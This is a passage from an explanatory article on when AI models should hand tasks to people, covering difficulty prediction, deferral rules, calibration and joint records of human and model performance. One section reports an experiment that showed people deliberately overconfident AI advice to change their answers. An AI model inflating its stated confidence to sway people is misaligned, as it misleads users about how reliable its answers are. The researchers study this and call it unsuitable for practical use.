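| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 25 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 39 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.42 | 19 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 29 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 55 | 40 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked the questions by difficulty most accurately on both exams. Given two questions at random, a model with correlations like these would rate the harder one higher roughly two times in three. These correlations are clearly better than the roughly 0.25 achieved by the winner of a 2024 competition that used the same doctors' questions. But the leading models rated the questions as much easier than examinees found them. GPT-5.6 Sol never rated a question for physician assistants above 58. Llama 3.3, a much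 older model, had average ratings closer to 50 but ranked the questions less accurately, so a realistic average is little evidence that a model can tell hard questions from easy ones.

Xiong and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred other questions from each exam, along with their true difficulty, and had it write a guide to what makes that exam's questions hard. In the guide for the doctors' exam, difficulty depended on how directly the main clue led to the right answer and whether other clues supported a wrong one, but not on the question's length. With the guide, Opus 5's average rating on the doctors' exam rose from 25 to 39, but its rank correlation stayed at 0.44. The other four commercial models ranked the questions less accurately with the guide. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training had likewise corrected people's average confidence but not their sensitivity to difficulty.

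Wang and colleagues found an even stronger tendency to call questions easy. When it wasn't given a role to play, GPT-5 labelled all the easy questions as easy, but also 89% of the medium ones and 57% of the hard ones. It labelled none of the hard questions as hard. GPT-5.4 did little better, while the older GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions. GPT-5's labels still partly followed the true order of difficulty, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1.

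Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be a "curse of knowledge", in which a capable model has trouble seeing what would trip up someone who knows less. Their results fit this explanation, since GPT-5's agreement with the true labels fell from 0.41 at the lowest reasoning setting to about 0.2 at the two highest. Perhaps a model that works out the answer first then finds the question easy, so its rating of how hard the question is for people partly reflects its own success.

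The reverse confusion can also occur. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast of its own success fitted GLM-5.2's results better than its own. Someone given only a number can't tell whether it estimates the model's chance of success or people's. Comparing the numbers with both the model's results and people's would show which they predict better.

Training on people's actual results helps more than rewording the prompt. A small language model that Wang and colleagues trained on about a thousand labelled questions reached a correlation of 0.63, better than any of the GPT models they tested. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Razavi and Powers in which a language model rated kindergarten to fifth-grade questions on features that experts had chosen. A statistical model then learned how those features related to difficulty, and its predictions correlated with the true values at up to 0.87. The wide range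 of grades may have made the questions easier to rank. No comparable list of features exists for medical questions.

### How long the work takes people

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The curve has the same form as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human completion time in place of fitted difficulty. An AI model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. On average, models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so the horizon is a convenient summary of what a model can do.

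However, how long a task takes a person differs from how likely they are to fail at it. A careful clerk will probably manage to copy out 500 invoices, though it takes hours, while most people may fail to solve a riddle that takes a minute. A long task may be hard for a model because it offers many chances to go wrong, even if every step is easy for a person.

The average trend also doesn't predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. Suppose that ten tasks each take people an hour, and that a model's time horizon is one hour. The model may have an even chance at each task, or it may always solve five of them and always fail the other five. The curve is the same in both cases. In the second case it would be very useful to know which five to give to someone else, but we can't use human time to identify them because it is the same for all ten, just as Expert A's forecast is 70%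 for every problem.

A similar problem arises when the items differ in difficulty. Suppose that people sort items into five difficulty levels of equal size, and a model solves 70% of the items at the easiest level, then 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% at the hardest. The correlation between level and average accuracy is −1, but the correlation between level and success on single items is only −0.28. If a manager gave all the items at the two hardest levels to a person, the model would have solved 35% of those items, and it would still fail 40% of the rest.

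## When does a model's difficulty rating justify handing the task to a person?

A model's low confidence is a reason to hand a task to a person only if the person would do sufficiently better on it. A difficulty rating can't establish that alone, because it predicts only the model's performance. The manager who gave a person every item at the two hardest levels knew that the model would have solved 35% of them. Handing them over was the right choice if the person solves half, unless the person's time is very expensive, but the wrong one if the person solves only a quarter.

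### The rule for a single task

Suppose that the model has a chance m of getting a task right and the person has a chance h. A wrong answer costs L, whoever gives it, and the person's time costs k. The model's own running cost is small enough to ignore. If the model keeps the task, the expected cost is (1 − m)L. If the person takes it, the expected cost is (1 − h)L + k. Handing over is cheaper when

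(1 − h)L + k < (1 − m)L

which rearranges to

h − m > k/L

A task should go to a person when their chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of their time divided by the cost of an error.

If a wrong answer costs $400 and the person's time costs $40, the person's chance of being right must be more than 10 points higher than the model's to justify handing over the task. When the model has a 55% chance, the person needs more than 65%. When the model has a 95% chance, the person would need more than 105%, so the model should keep the task no matter how good the person is. High confidence, if it is accurate, can therefore be enough reason for the model to keep a task, but the decision to hand one over always depends on the person's chance as well.

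Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the same rule for a cheap model that can pass items to an expensive one. They also show that a wrong decision adds exactly the difference between the expected costs of keeping the item and passing it on. If the person in the example has a 64% chance of success and gets the task anyway, the average loss is only $4, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly where one party is much better than the other.

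Often the person has time for only a fixed number of tasks. It is then best to hand over the ones with the largest gap h − m, which is equivalent to setting a minimum gap and raising it until the person has just enough work. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses a consultation fee as the threshold, so asking an expert is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee.

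### When a confidence threshold is enough

Many systems follow a simpler rule, in which the model answers when its confidence is above a fixed threshold and otherwise passes the item on. C. K. Chow published the classic version in 1970, for machines that recognise patterns. In Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount c for a refusal to answer, so the machine should answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers if that chance is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the machine's estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

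Chow's rule doesn't specify what happens to the refused items. If a person answers them, the cost of a refusal is the person's expected errors plus their time, so c = (1 − h) + k/L. The threshold 1 − c is then h − k/L, as in the rule derived above. But c is fixed only if h is the same on every item. For example, if a person has a 75% chance of being right on every item, and their time costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 65%.

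The rule also requires accurate estimates of the model's chance of success. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), gives the same warning about confidence estimated from data. Gemini 3 Pro was so overconfident about software repairs that a threshold of 65% would have handed almost none of them to a person.

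### One hundred items and three different people

Suppose that a model rates 60 of 100 items as easy and gets 95% of them right, and rates the other 40 as hard and gets 55% of those right. Alone it scores 57 + 22 = 79. A person averages 75% over the same 100 items. Since 75% is well above 55%, a manager gives the person the 40 hard items. (The person's time is free for now.)

| The person | Accuracy on the easy items | Accuracy on the hard items | Team's score |
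|---|---|---|---|
| Is equally good on all items | 75% | 75% | 87 |
| Finds the same items hard | 90% | 52.5% | 78 |
| Is better on the model's hard items | 65% | 90% | 93 |

All three people would score 75 alone, and the model's ratings are equally good in every row. But in the second row the team scores lower than the model would have alone, even though the person worked through 40 items. In the other two rows the team scores higher than either member would alone, which researchers call complementarity. The model's record and the person's average are the same in all three rows, so the manager can't use them to tell which row applies.

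The first row describes a person whose accuracy never varies, which is rarely realistic. The internists in the vignette experiment did far worse on the harder cases. People and models also find some of the same items hard, so many real cases probably lie between the first two rows.

A person who averages 75% accuracy can do much worse on hard items than on easy ones before handing them the hard items stops helping. The benefit disappears when their accuracy is 55% on the hard items and about 88% on the easy ones, a gap of 33 points. If the person's time on an item counts as a tenth of an error, they need 65% on the hard items, and a gap of 17 points removes the benefit.

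In the second row, the model's confidence still ranks the items correctly. The model is 5 points better than the person on the easy items and 2.5 points better on the hard ones, so handing over the hard items does the least harm. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold can match the best possible rule whenever the model's chance of success and its advantage over the other party put the items in the same order. This is always true when the person is equally good on every item, but it can also be true when they aren't. Here any threshold below 55% gives the best result, because the model then keeps everything. The manager's mistake was to base the threshold on the person's average accuracy over all 100 items instead of their accuracy on the hard ones.

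### When the person can pick the right hard items

The second person might still be useful. Suppose she looks through the 40 hard items and correctly predicts that she has a 90% chance of success on 16 of them and a 27.5% chance on the other 24. Her average on the hard items is still 52.5%. If she takes only the 16, and the model is right 55% of the time on both groups, the team gets 57 easy items right, plus 14.4 of her 16 and 13.2 of the remaining 24. The total is 84.6, compared with 78 if she takes all 40.

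The model gives all 40 items the same rating, so its confidence can't produce this division. The person's forecasts can, if they are good enough. They would have an AUROC of 0.80 on the hard items alone, about the same as Expert B's on all 100 of her problems. Most of the doctors in the studies above discriminated much less well.

The forecasts also take time, since she has to look at 40 items to find the 16 she will answer. If looking at an item counts as 0.05 errors and answering one counts as 0.1, her time counts as 3.6 errors (40 × 0.05 + 16 × 0.1). She prevents 5.6 errors compared with the model working alone, so the net benefit is equal to preventing 2 errors.

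All of this assumes that the model does equally well on the two groups, and its average of 55% doesn't guarantee that.

| Model's accuracy on her 16 | Model's accuracy on the other 24 | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 35% | 79.8 |
| 55% | 55% | 84.6 |
| 25% | 75% | 89.4 |

In the first row, the model would have solved most of the items she is good at, so she adds less than one correct answer. Her forecasts are equally accurate in all three rows, so the manager needs the model's results on the items she chose to judge how useful those forecasts are.

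### Learning to defer

Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have tried to estimate from data how likely the model and the person each are to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this learning to defer. Their model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a decision-maker, and training scores the system's final answer, whichever of them gave it. In the older method, rejection learning, the model receives the same penalty every time it passes. *Predict Responsibly* proves that the two methods are equivalent if the decision-maker's expected loss is the same on every case, as Chow's rule assumes.

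Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on a rare type without pigment. A confidence threshold would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should make the prediction despite its low confidence. They had trouble getting real decision data, so they tested their method with simulated decision-makers.

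*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) extends the method to tasks with more than two possible answers. If time is ignored, its optimal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. During training, the model gets credit for the correct answer, and also for "defer" if the expert was right about that example. The training data must therefore include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones.

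They tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 online workers. They simulated an annotator by drawing answers at random from the workers' labels. The simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time on average, but even on this simple task its accuracy varied by category, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses.

Mozannar and Sontag's system got 96.3% right. An earlier method, which estimates the model's and the annotator's confidence separately and lets the more confident one answer, got 95.1%, about the same as the annotator alone. But Mozannar and Sontag's system sent 48% of the images to the annotator, while the earlier method sent about 21%. Whether an extra 1.2 points is worth more than twice the human work depends on k/L.

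Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that comparing two separate confidence estimates is correct in principle, but they object that training a model alone wastes effort on items the expert could handle anyway. Training the model and the routing rule together can focus the model on the expert's weak points. In one test, with only 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten kinds of object, joint training got 70.1% right, compared with 62.3% for the separate method. A hospital that buys a finished model can't get this benefit because it can only train the routing rule.

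Jitkrittum and colleagues studied that case, where both parties are fixed. They found that a confidence threshold does badly when the second party is a specialist. It sends over every item the first model finds difficult, including those outside the specialist's field, where the specialist may do even worse. A threshold also does badly on items whose recorded answers are partly random, because the first model's confidence is low but nobody else can do better than chance either. A photograph too blurred for anyone to read would have the same effect in a clinic. They propose training a small additional model to predict the difference between the two parties' chances of success.

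### Which assumption does the data support?

If we divide tasks using only the model's confidence, we assume that the person is equally good on every item. We could just as well assume that the model is equally good on every item and only the person's accuracy varies. The person would then keep every item on which she forecasts her own accuracy to be higher than the model's average.

In the 100-item example, the model averages 79%. The second person forecasts 90% on the 60 easy items and on 16 of the hard ones, so under this assumption she would keep 76 items and leave 24 to the model. The team would score 68.4 + 13.2 = 81.6. That beats the model alone but is three points worse than giving her only the 16 hard items, and she would do almost five times as much work. The team loses the three points on the easy items, where the model is right 95% of the time, not its average of 79%.

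| Assumption | Rule that follows | Data that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's accuracy varies | The model passes on items below a fixed confidence | The person does equally well at every level of the model's confidence |
| Only the person's accuracy varies | The person keeps items above a fixed forecast | The model does equally well at every level of the person's forecasts |
| Both vary | Compare the two chances on each item | Each party's chances, estimated from results on the same items |
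| Neither varies | Give everything to the better party, allowing for the cost of time | Both do equally well on every kind of item that anyone can distinguish |

A joint record is data showing how the person and the model each did on the same items. The first two rows require one as much as the third does, because ignoring variation in the person's accuracy is justified only after checking how the person does on items the model finds easy and on items it finds hard.

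A small joint record can rule out the worst mistakes. If the person is right on 90% of 60 easy items and 52.5% of 40 hard ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Showing that the person is better than the model takes more data. If the person scored 75% and the model 55% on the same 40 hard items, the difference would be only borderline statistically significant, assuming their mistakes are independent.

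In ordinary work, most records show how either the model or the person did on an item, but not both. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* notes that the losses of experts whom nobody consulted are generally unavailable. The model's missing results are easier to get than the person's. Once a person has done the hard items and the right answers are known, running the model on the same items costs little. To find out how the person would have done on the items the model kept, the organisation has to pay a person to do some of them too, preferably a random sample.

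Some recent methods still leave out the person's errors. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's expected loss on each input and proposes deferring to an expert when that loss exceeds a threshold. But choosing between the model and the expert also requires an estimate of the expert's loss. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited time and treats every review they complete as correct. In the 100-item example, this assumption would give the team a score of 97 whichever of the three people did the work. It would also hide the mistake, because the records would mark all of the person's answers as right. The assumption is reasonable if the expert's verdict defines the correct answer, as it may when a company applies its own content policy, but not for a diagnosis that a biopsy could overturn.

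Expert answers are expensive, which may explain why people make these assumptions. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), the standard methods used 8,000 labels from each expert on one dataset and 50,000 on another, while the paper's own method used 840 and 1,500. For each item, this method produces a set of plausible answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the model gives it, and if it has several, the item goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those answers apart.

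This is an easy way to account for how each person's accuracy varies with the kind of item. It doesn't directly check that the chosen expert is better than the model on the ambiguous items, although Bary and colleagues adjust how often the system defers to maximize overall accuracy. For one dataset, all their experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%, so it isn't clear how much data real specialists would have to provide.

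### Predicting failure and predicting what would help

*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) directly tested whether predicting failure is enough to choose the right kind of help. The researchers ran the model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways: answering directly, correcting its own work repeatedly, working as a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and working as a group of agents that shared and approved candidate answers. None of the help came from people. Because every method ran on every problem, the researchers had a record of how all four did on the same problems, which is usually missing.

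On the 423 problems they set aside for testing, the methods differed greatly in cost, measured in tokens.

| Method | Average tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18,200 | 56.3% |
| Self-correction | 47,600 | 78.5% |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 401,900 | 84.9% |
| Group deliberation | 622,100 | 88.9% |

After each direct answer, the researchers asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested how well low estimates predicted four things across nearly all the problems. Their measure was average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged problems that belong to the target group, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random scoring would give an average precision equal to the target group's share of all problems.

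| What the model's doubt had to predict | Share of problems | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct answer is wrong | 43.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Some form of help would fix it | 36.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The three-role team is the cheapest method that works | 8.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Only group deliberation works | 4.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The model's uncertainty predicted whether it needed help much better than it predicted which expensive method would work. The drop in average precision exaggerates this contrast because the last two groups are rare. In every row, average precision is about twice what a random score would get. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common a group is, falls less steeply but still substantially.

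Asking the model to choose a method for each problem didn't fix this. gpt-oss-120b read each problem and picked one of the four methods, or none, before attempting it. It solved 73.8% of the test problems this way, with an average of 71,300 tokens. Using self-correction on every problem would have solved more with fewer tokens.

Yang and colleagues got a better result with a simple threshold. If the model put its chance of success at 70% or more, it answered directly, and otherwise it used self-correction. This solved 78.0% of the problems with 45,000 tokens. The policy is more efficient than letting the model choose, as they say, but it hardly differs from always using self-correction. The model's forecasts separated solvable from unsolvable problems well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but they saved only about 5% of the tokens, because self-correction used few enough tokens to be practical for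 almost every problem. The value of a good self-prediction therefore depends on how many resources the help requires, and in that respect a specialist who charges by the hour is more like group deliberation than self-correction.

With hindsight, choosing the method that solved each problem with the fewest tokens would have solved 92.4% of the problems with 101,100 tokens, about a sixth as many as using group deliberation on everything. Some of that advantage is luck, since each method ran only once per problem and a second run might have gone differently. Group deliberation used the most tokens but wasn't always the best method. Of the problems that the two methods using the fewest tokens failed to solve, the three-role team solved 11% that group deliberation didn't.

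Even the forecasts of failure were unreliable outside mathematics. On two sets of biology questions, the AUROC for gpt-oss-120b was only 0.58 and 0.61, while Gemma 4 31B reached 0.86 and 0.73. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), a follow-up on the biology benchmark, tested routing questions by their meaning and waiting for the model's output before deciding whether to pass a question on. Both brought small, uncertain gains.

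## Is it enough that both the person and the model are well calibrated?

It is not enough for both the person and the model to be well calibrated. Calibration measures how often each is right at a given level of confidence, but not which one is right when they disagree. A perfectly calibrated person and model can therefore do worse together than either would alone.

Suppose the model and the person each state a probability that the answer is yes in each of 150 yes-or-no cases. Each would answer "yes" above 50% and "no" below it.

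| Cases | Model's probability of yes | Person's probability of yes | Cases where the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

The model assigns a 90% probability of "yes" to 100 cases, and the answer is yes in 90 of them. It assigns 40% to another 50 cases, and the answer is yes in 20. The person's record is the same, so both are perfectly calibrated. Working alone, each would get 90 of the "yes" cases and 30 of the "no" cases right, for a score of 120 out of 150.

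Suppose the person and the model follow whichever is more confident. In all 20 cases where they disagree, one gives "yes" a 90% chance and the other gives it 40%, which is only 60% confidence in "no". They therefore answer "yes" and are wrong every time, so the score drops to 110. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% in those cases, which still means "yes", so the score is the same.

A routing rule with a confidence threshold does no better. The model is right 90% of the time when it states 90% and 60% of the time when it states 40%, while the person averages 80%. A manager who assumes that the person is equally good on every case would give her the 50 cases on which the model is less sure. She gets 20 of them right, and the model would have got 30, so the score is again 110.

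A joint record would show that the less confident party is right in every disagreement, and following that party scores 130. It would also show that the person is right in all 100 cases where the model's stated confidence is 90%. The best way to delegate is therefore to give her the cases where the model is most confident and leave the rest to the model. This also scores 130.

Separate records can't show any of this. Suppose the answer is yes in all 20 disagreements, in 80 of the 90 cases where both state 90%, and in 10 of the 40 where both state 40%. Both parties are still perfectly calibrated and score 120 alone, but each rule has the opposite effect.

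| Rule | Score if disagreements are all "no" | Score if disagreements are all "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the same party | 120 | 120 |
| Follow the more confident party | 110 | 130 |
| Follow the less confident party | 130 | 110 |

### A theorem about every such rule

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider all fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it never gets fewer cases right than the less accurate party, whatever the mix of cases. They prove that a reliable rule must in effect always follow the same party, except that it may switch when another party is certain, which means stating exactly 0% or 100%.

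This is a much lower bar than complementarity, because the rule only has to match the worse party.

The proof constructs a set of cases on which a given rule fails. For the rule of following the more confident party, it starts with 32 cases of three kinds, X, Y and Z. The model can't tell X from Y, and the person can't tell X from Z.

| Kind | Cases | Answer | Model's probability of yes | Person's probability of yes |
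|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | No | 90% | 40% |
| Y | 27 | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| Z | 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |

The person and the model are both calibrated. In the first 32 cases, the model answers "yes" every time and gets 29 right. The person gets X and Y right and Z wrong, for a total of 30 right. The rule also gives "yes" every time, so it gets 29 right, the same as the model and one fewer than the person. If we add another 32 cases with the roles of the model and the person swapped, each of them gets 59 of the 64 right and the rule gets 58.

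The same construction works for any rule that doesn't always follow the person. Such a rule must disagree with her at some pair of probabilities, p from the model and q from the person. Suppose the rule answers "yes" there and she answers "no". Suppose also that the pair occurs only on X cases, where the correct answer is always "no", and that for every X case there are p/(1 − p) Y cases and q/(1 − q) Z cases, where it is always "yes". Both parties are then calibrated. Because the person answered "no", q is below 50%, so there are fewer Z cases than X cases. She therefore gains more on X than she loses on Z, and does better than the rule overall. By similar reasoning, the model does at least as well as the rule. If the rule doesn't always follow the model either, a second set of cases can be built in which the model does better than the rule, and when the two sets are mixed, the rule does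 worse than both parties.

Certainty is an exception because a calibrated party that states 100% confidence is always right, even when the other party disagrees. Even 99% isn't enough, since the few errors could all occur in cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other correct only obvious mistakes. But this requires people who are reliably right when they feel certain, which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants were not.

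The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a sensible rule will fail in practice. It also applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. Under the Brier score, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the party with the worse score. In the original 150 cases, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.140 to 0.132 but reduces the number of right answers from 120 to 110. The averaged probabilities are closer to the truth overall, but they fall on the wrong side of 50% in all 20 disagreements.

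Peng and colleagues identify two things that help other methods of combining predictions succeed. The first is independence. If the model's and the person's evidence were independent given the right answer, Bayes' rule would put the chance of yes in the disagreements at about 69%, and following the more confident party would make sense. But nobody can guarantee that a person and a model err independently, especially if they rely on the same features of a case. The second is data on how the two parties' predictions, taken together, relate to the right answers, which a joint record provides.

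### How finely must a routing rule sort cases?

A joint record is useful only if it groups cases in a way that shows where each party is better. Nalisnick and colleagues study this using their definition of calibration relative to a grouping of cases. Expert A met only the weakest version, in which all his problems form a single group. In the strongest version, every distinguishable case has its own group, so the predictor must state the exact probability for each. A doctor might fall in between, with probabilities that are right on average within each age group but too high for some patients and too low for others.

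When one party answers alone, delegation doesn't change that party's calibration. How well the work is divided depends on the routing rule, which estimates the person's chance of being right and gives them the case when that estimate exceeds the model's confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that the model's confidence is accurate within its own groups of cases, and they ignore ties. They prove that a calibrated routing rule makes as few errors as possible if and only if it never groups cases where the person is better with cases where the model is better.

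Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 X-rays. A radiologist is right on 90% of the 50 that show an old injury and on 40% of the other 50, for an average of 65%. Treating all the X-rays as one group assigns them to the model, which gets 70 right. Separating the two kinds gives her the 50 with old injuries, and the team gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. If she were right on 95% and 75% instead, one group would be enough because she would be better than the model on both kinds. As with Chow's rule, the assignment depends only on whether her chance of success is above or below a threshold, here the model's 70%.

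The more specialised a person's skill is, the more such boundaries the rule has to find, and it needs results from both the person and the model on each side of every boundary. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is hard to verify even for moderately fine groupings. They also suggest that a rule that tracked a person's skill closely enough might make her unnecessary. This doesn't always follow, because a hospital may know that a cardiologist is reliable on a certain kind of scan without having any other way to read it.

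One practical recommendation is to give the routing rule the model's confidence along with the case itself, so that the rule doesn't have to learn separately where the model is weak. Madras and colleagues did this in their original method for learning to defer, but most later systems don't.

### What only the person knows

Now suppose the X-rays don't show the old injuries, and the radiologist knows about them only from talking to the patients. The routing rule then has no way to tell the 100 cases apart. Its best option is to leave them all with the model, which gets 70 right, ten fewer than would be possible with her knowledge. A larger joint record won't recover those ten if it contains only the information available to the system. Nalisnick and colleagues show that some loss remains if the person's private information ever changes which party is better.

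People are often involved because they have information the model lacks. If the model makes the best possible use of everything in an X-ray, a doctor can outperform it only by knowing something that isn't in the X-ray. Because the system lacks that information, it may be unable to identify the cases in which it should consult her.

One remedy is to let the person forecast which cases she will get right, as the person in the 100-item example did. Another is to collect her answer on every case and combine it with the model's probabilities, which Nalisnick and colleagues consider more natural when she has a lot of private information. But this saves no human labour, and calibration doesn't guarantee a good result here either. A common method treats the person's answer as independent evidence. Suppose yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and a model that has extracted all the relevant information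 from a photograph gives an 80% chance of yes. A person who is right 80% of the time looks at the same photograph and also says yes. The method raises the probability to 94%, but it should stay at 80% because her answer added no information.

They tested this method on nearly 29,000 classifications of everyday photographs by 145 people. They made an image classifier's confidence more or less extreme and combined each version with the people's answers. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combined predictions. For photographs of skin lesions, they used a simulated person who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. In this test the best-calibrated classifier produced the best combined predictions, because the classifier and the simulated person used different information. Real dermatologists see the lesion as well as the patient, so their situation is somewhere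 between these two.

### Is calibration even necessary?

Delegation doesn't require good calibration if there is a joint record. Suppose the model's stated confidence in the 150-case example were 99% where it is now 90%, and 5% where it is now 40%. The model would be badly calibrated, but the record would still show that the person gets 100 out of 100 right in one group and 20 out of 50 in the other, so the routing would stay the same. Calibration matters more when there is no such record and a manager has to compare the model's stated confidence with an estimate of the person's accuracy.

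When the model only advises, it gives its answer and its confidence, and the person makes every decision. No cases are routed, so the stated confidence can help only by changing what she does. Whether it needs to be calibrated depends on how she responds to it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational person never becomes less inclined to decide "yes" when either her own confidence in yes or the model's goes up. They prove that deciding this way can prevent her from making the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

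A larger version of the 150-case example shows how. Both parties state 90% on 180 cases, all of which are yes. On another 40 cases, one party states 90% and the other 40%, with each party giving the higher figure in 20 of them. All 40 are no. Both state 40% on the remaining 30, of which 20 are yes. Each party is still calibrated. The best policy is to answer "yes" when both state 90%, "no" when they disagree, and "yes" when both state 40%, which gets 240 of the 250 cases right. But few people would answer "no" when one party is confident of yes and "yes" when neither is. The best policy without this reversal gets 230 right.

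### Aligning the model's confidence with the person's

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further requirement, which they call human-alignment. If the model and the person are both at least as confident of yes in one group of cases as in a second, then yes must be at least as common in the first group as in the second. When this holds exactly, at least one of the best policies follows the rational person's habit, but she still has to discover that policy.

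One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the person's own confidence. In the original 150 cases, the model's 90% would change to 0% where the person states 40%, and to 100% where she also states 90%. Following the corrected model would score 130. This correction requires asking the person for her probability first and comparing past pairs of probabilities with the right answers. A joint record is therefore still needed, even though the person is taking advice and no cases are delegated.

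They looked for signs of the benefit in existing data on four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising American cities. Advice improved people's judgements on all four. The cities task, where alignment was closest, was the only one on which people with advice beat the model alone. They urge caution about this conclusion because the tasks differed in many other ways.

In a later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) deliberately varied how well the model's confidence aligned with people's own. Of the 703 people involved, 302 only supplied data for correcting the model. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the model's probability of red and could change their guess. Three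 groups had the same perfectly calibrated model, but the researchers biased the cards that participants saw so that the alignment was better in some groups than in others.

When a participant's first guess wasn't the best one available, better alignment made the final guess at least 15 percentage points more likely to be the best. But each group saw differently biased cards, so the model also disagreed with participants more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave it more chances to correct them.

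A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison. It saw cards biased in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the model for different levels of human confidence. This reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by only about 2 points. A more thorough correction might improve them further, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

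Alignment may also make it easier to learn how to use advice. If a person distinguishes four levels of her own confidence and the model has 13, then without alignment she has to learn what to do in each of 52 combinations. With alignment, she only has to learn four thresholds for the model's confidence, one for each level of her own. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures the difference in regret, the total loss over T decisions compared with the best policy. Without alignment, regret in the hardest situations grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H is the number of human confidence levels and B the number of model confidence levels. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps regret on the order of √(H × T × log T), which does not depend on B.

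They ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment did better than one that didn't, except when predicting people's incomes from census data, where alignment was poorest. No people did the learning in these tests. The theory also assumes that the right answer becomes known whatever the person decides, but a bank may never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

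### Deliberately overconfident advice

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) describes an experiment that deliberately made advice less calibrated. The "AI" was the average of earlier participants' answers to the same four kinds of question, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated. People changed their response only about half the time after seeing this advice. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how people reacted to advice and used it to find a more effective way to present the confidence. The modified advice recommended the same answers but showed much higher confidence in them.

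New participants then received either the original advice or the overconfident version, with 50 people on each task. The overconfident advice improved final accuracy on most tasks. In a British sample that did two of the tasks, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points overall: 8.5 on paintings and 1.7 on cities.

This advice was usually more accurate than the people receiving it. On paintings, it was right 90% of the time, while people in the earlier study were right 64% of the time before any advice. If people give too little weight to a better source, exaggerating its confidence can push them closer to the right answer. It would do harm when the person is better than the model, or when people already trust the model too much. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts or tell participants which answers were right. They agree that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical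 use.

The result doesn't carry over to delegation, because a rule assigns the cases and there is no reluctance to overcome. Inflating the model's confidence would only leave more cases with the model, and raising the threshold to match would restore the original routing.

### Can people learn what a model's confidence means?

People who work with a model long enough may learn to mentally correct its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 trials each. Participants briefly watched coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had more and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

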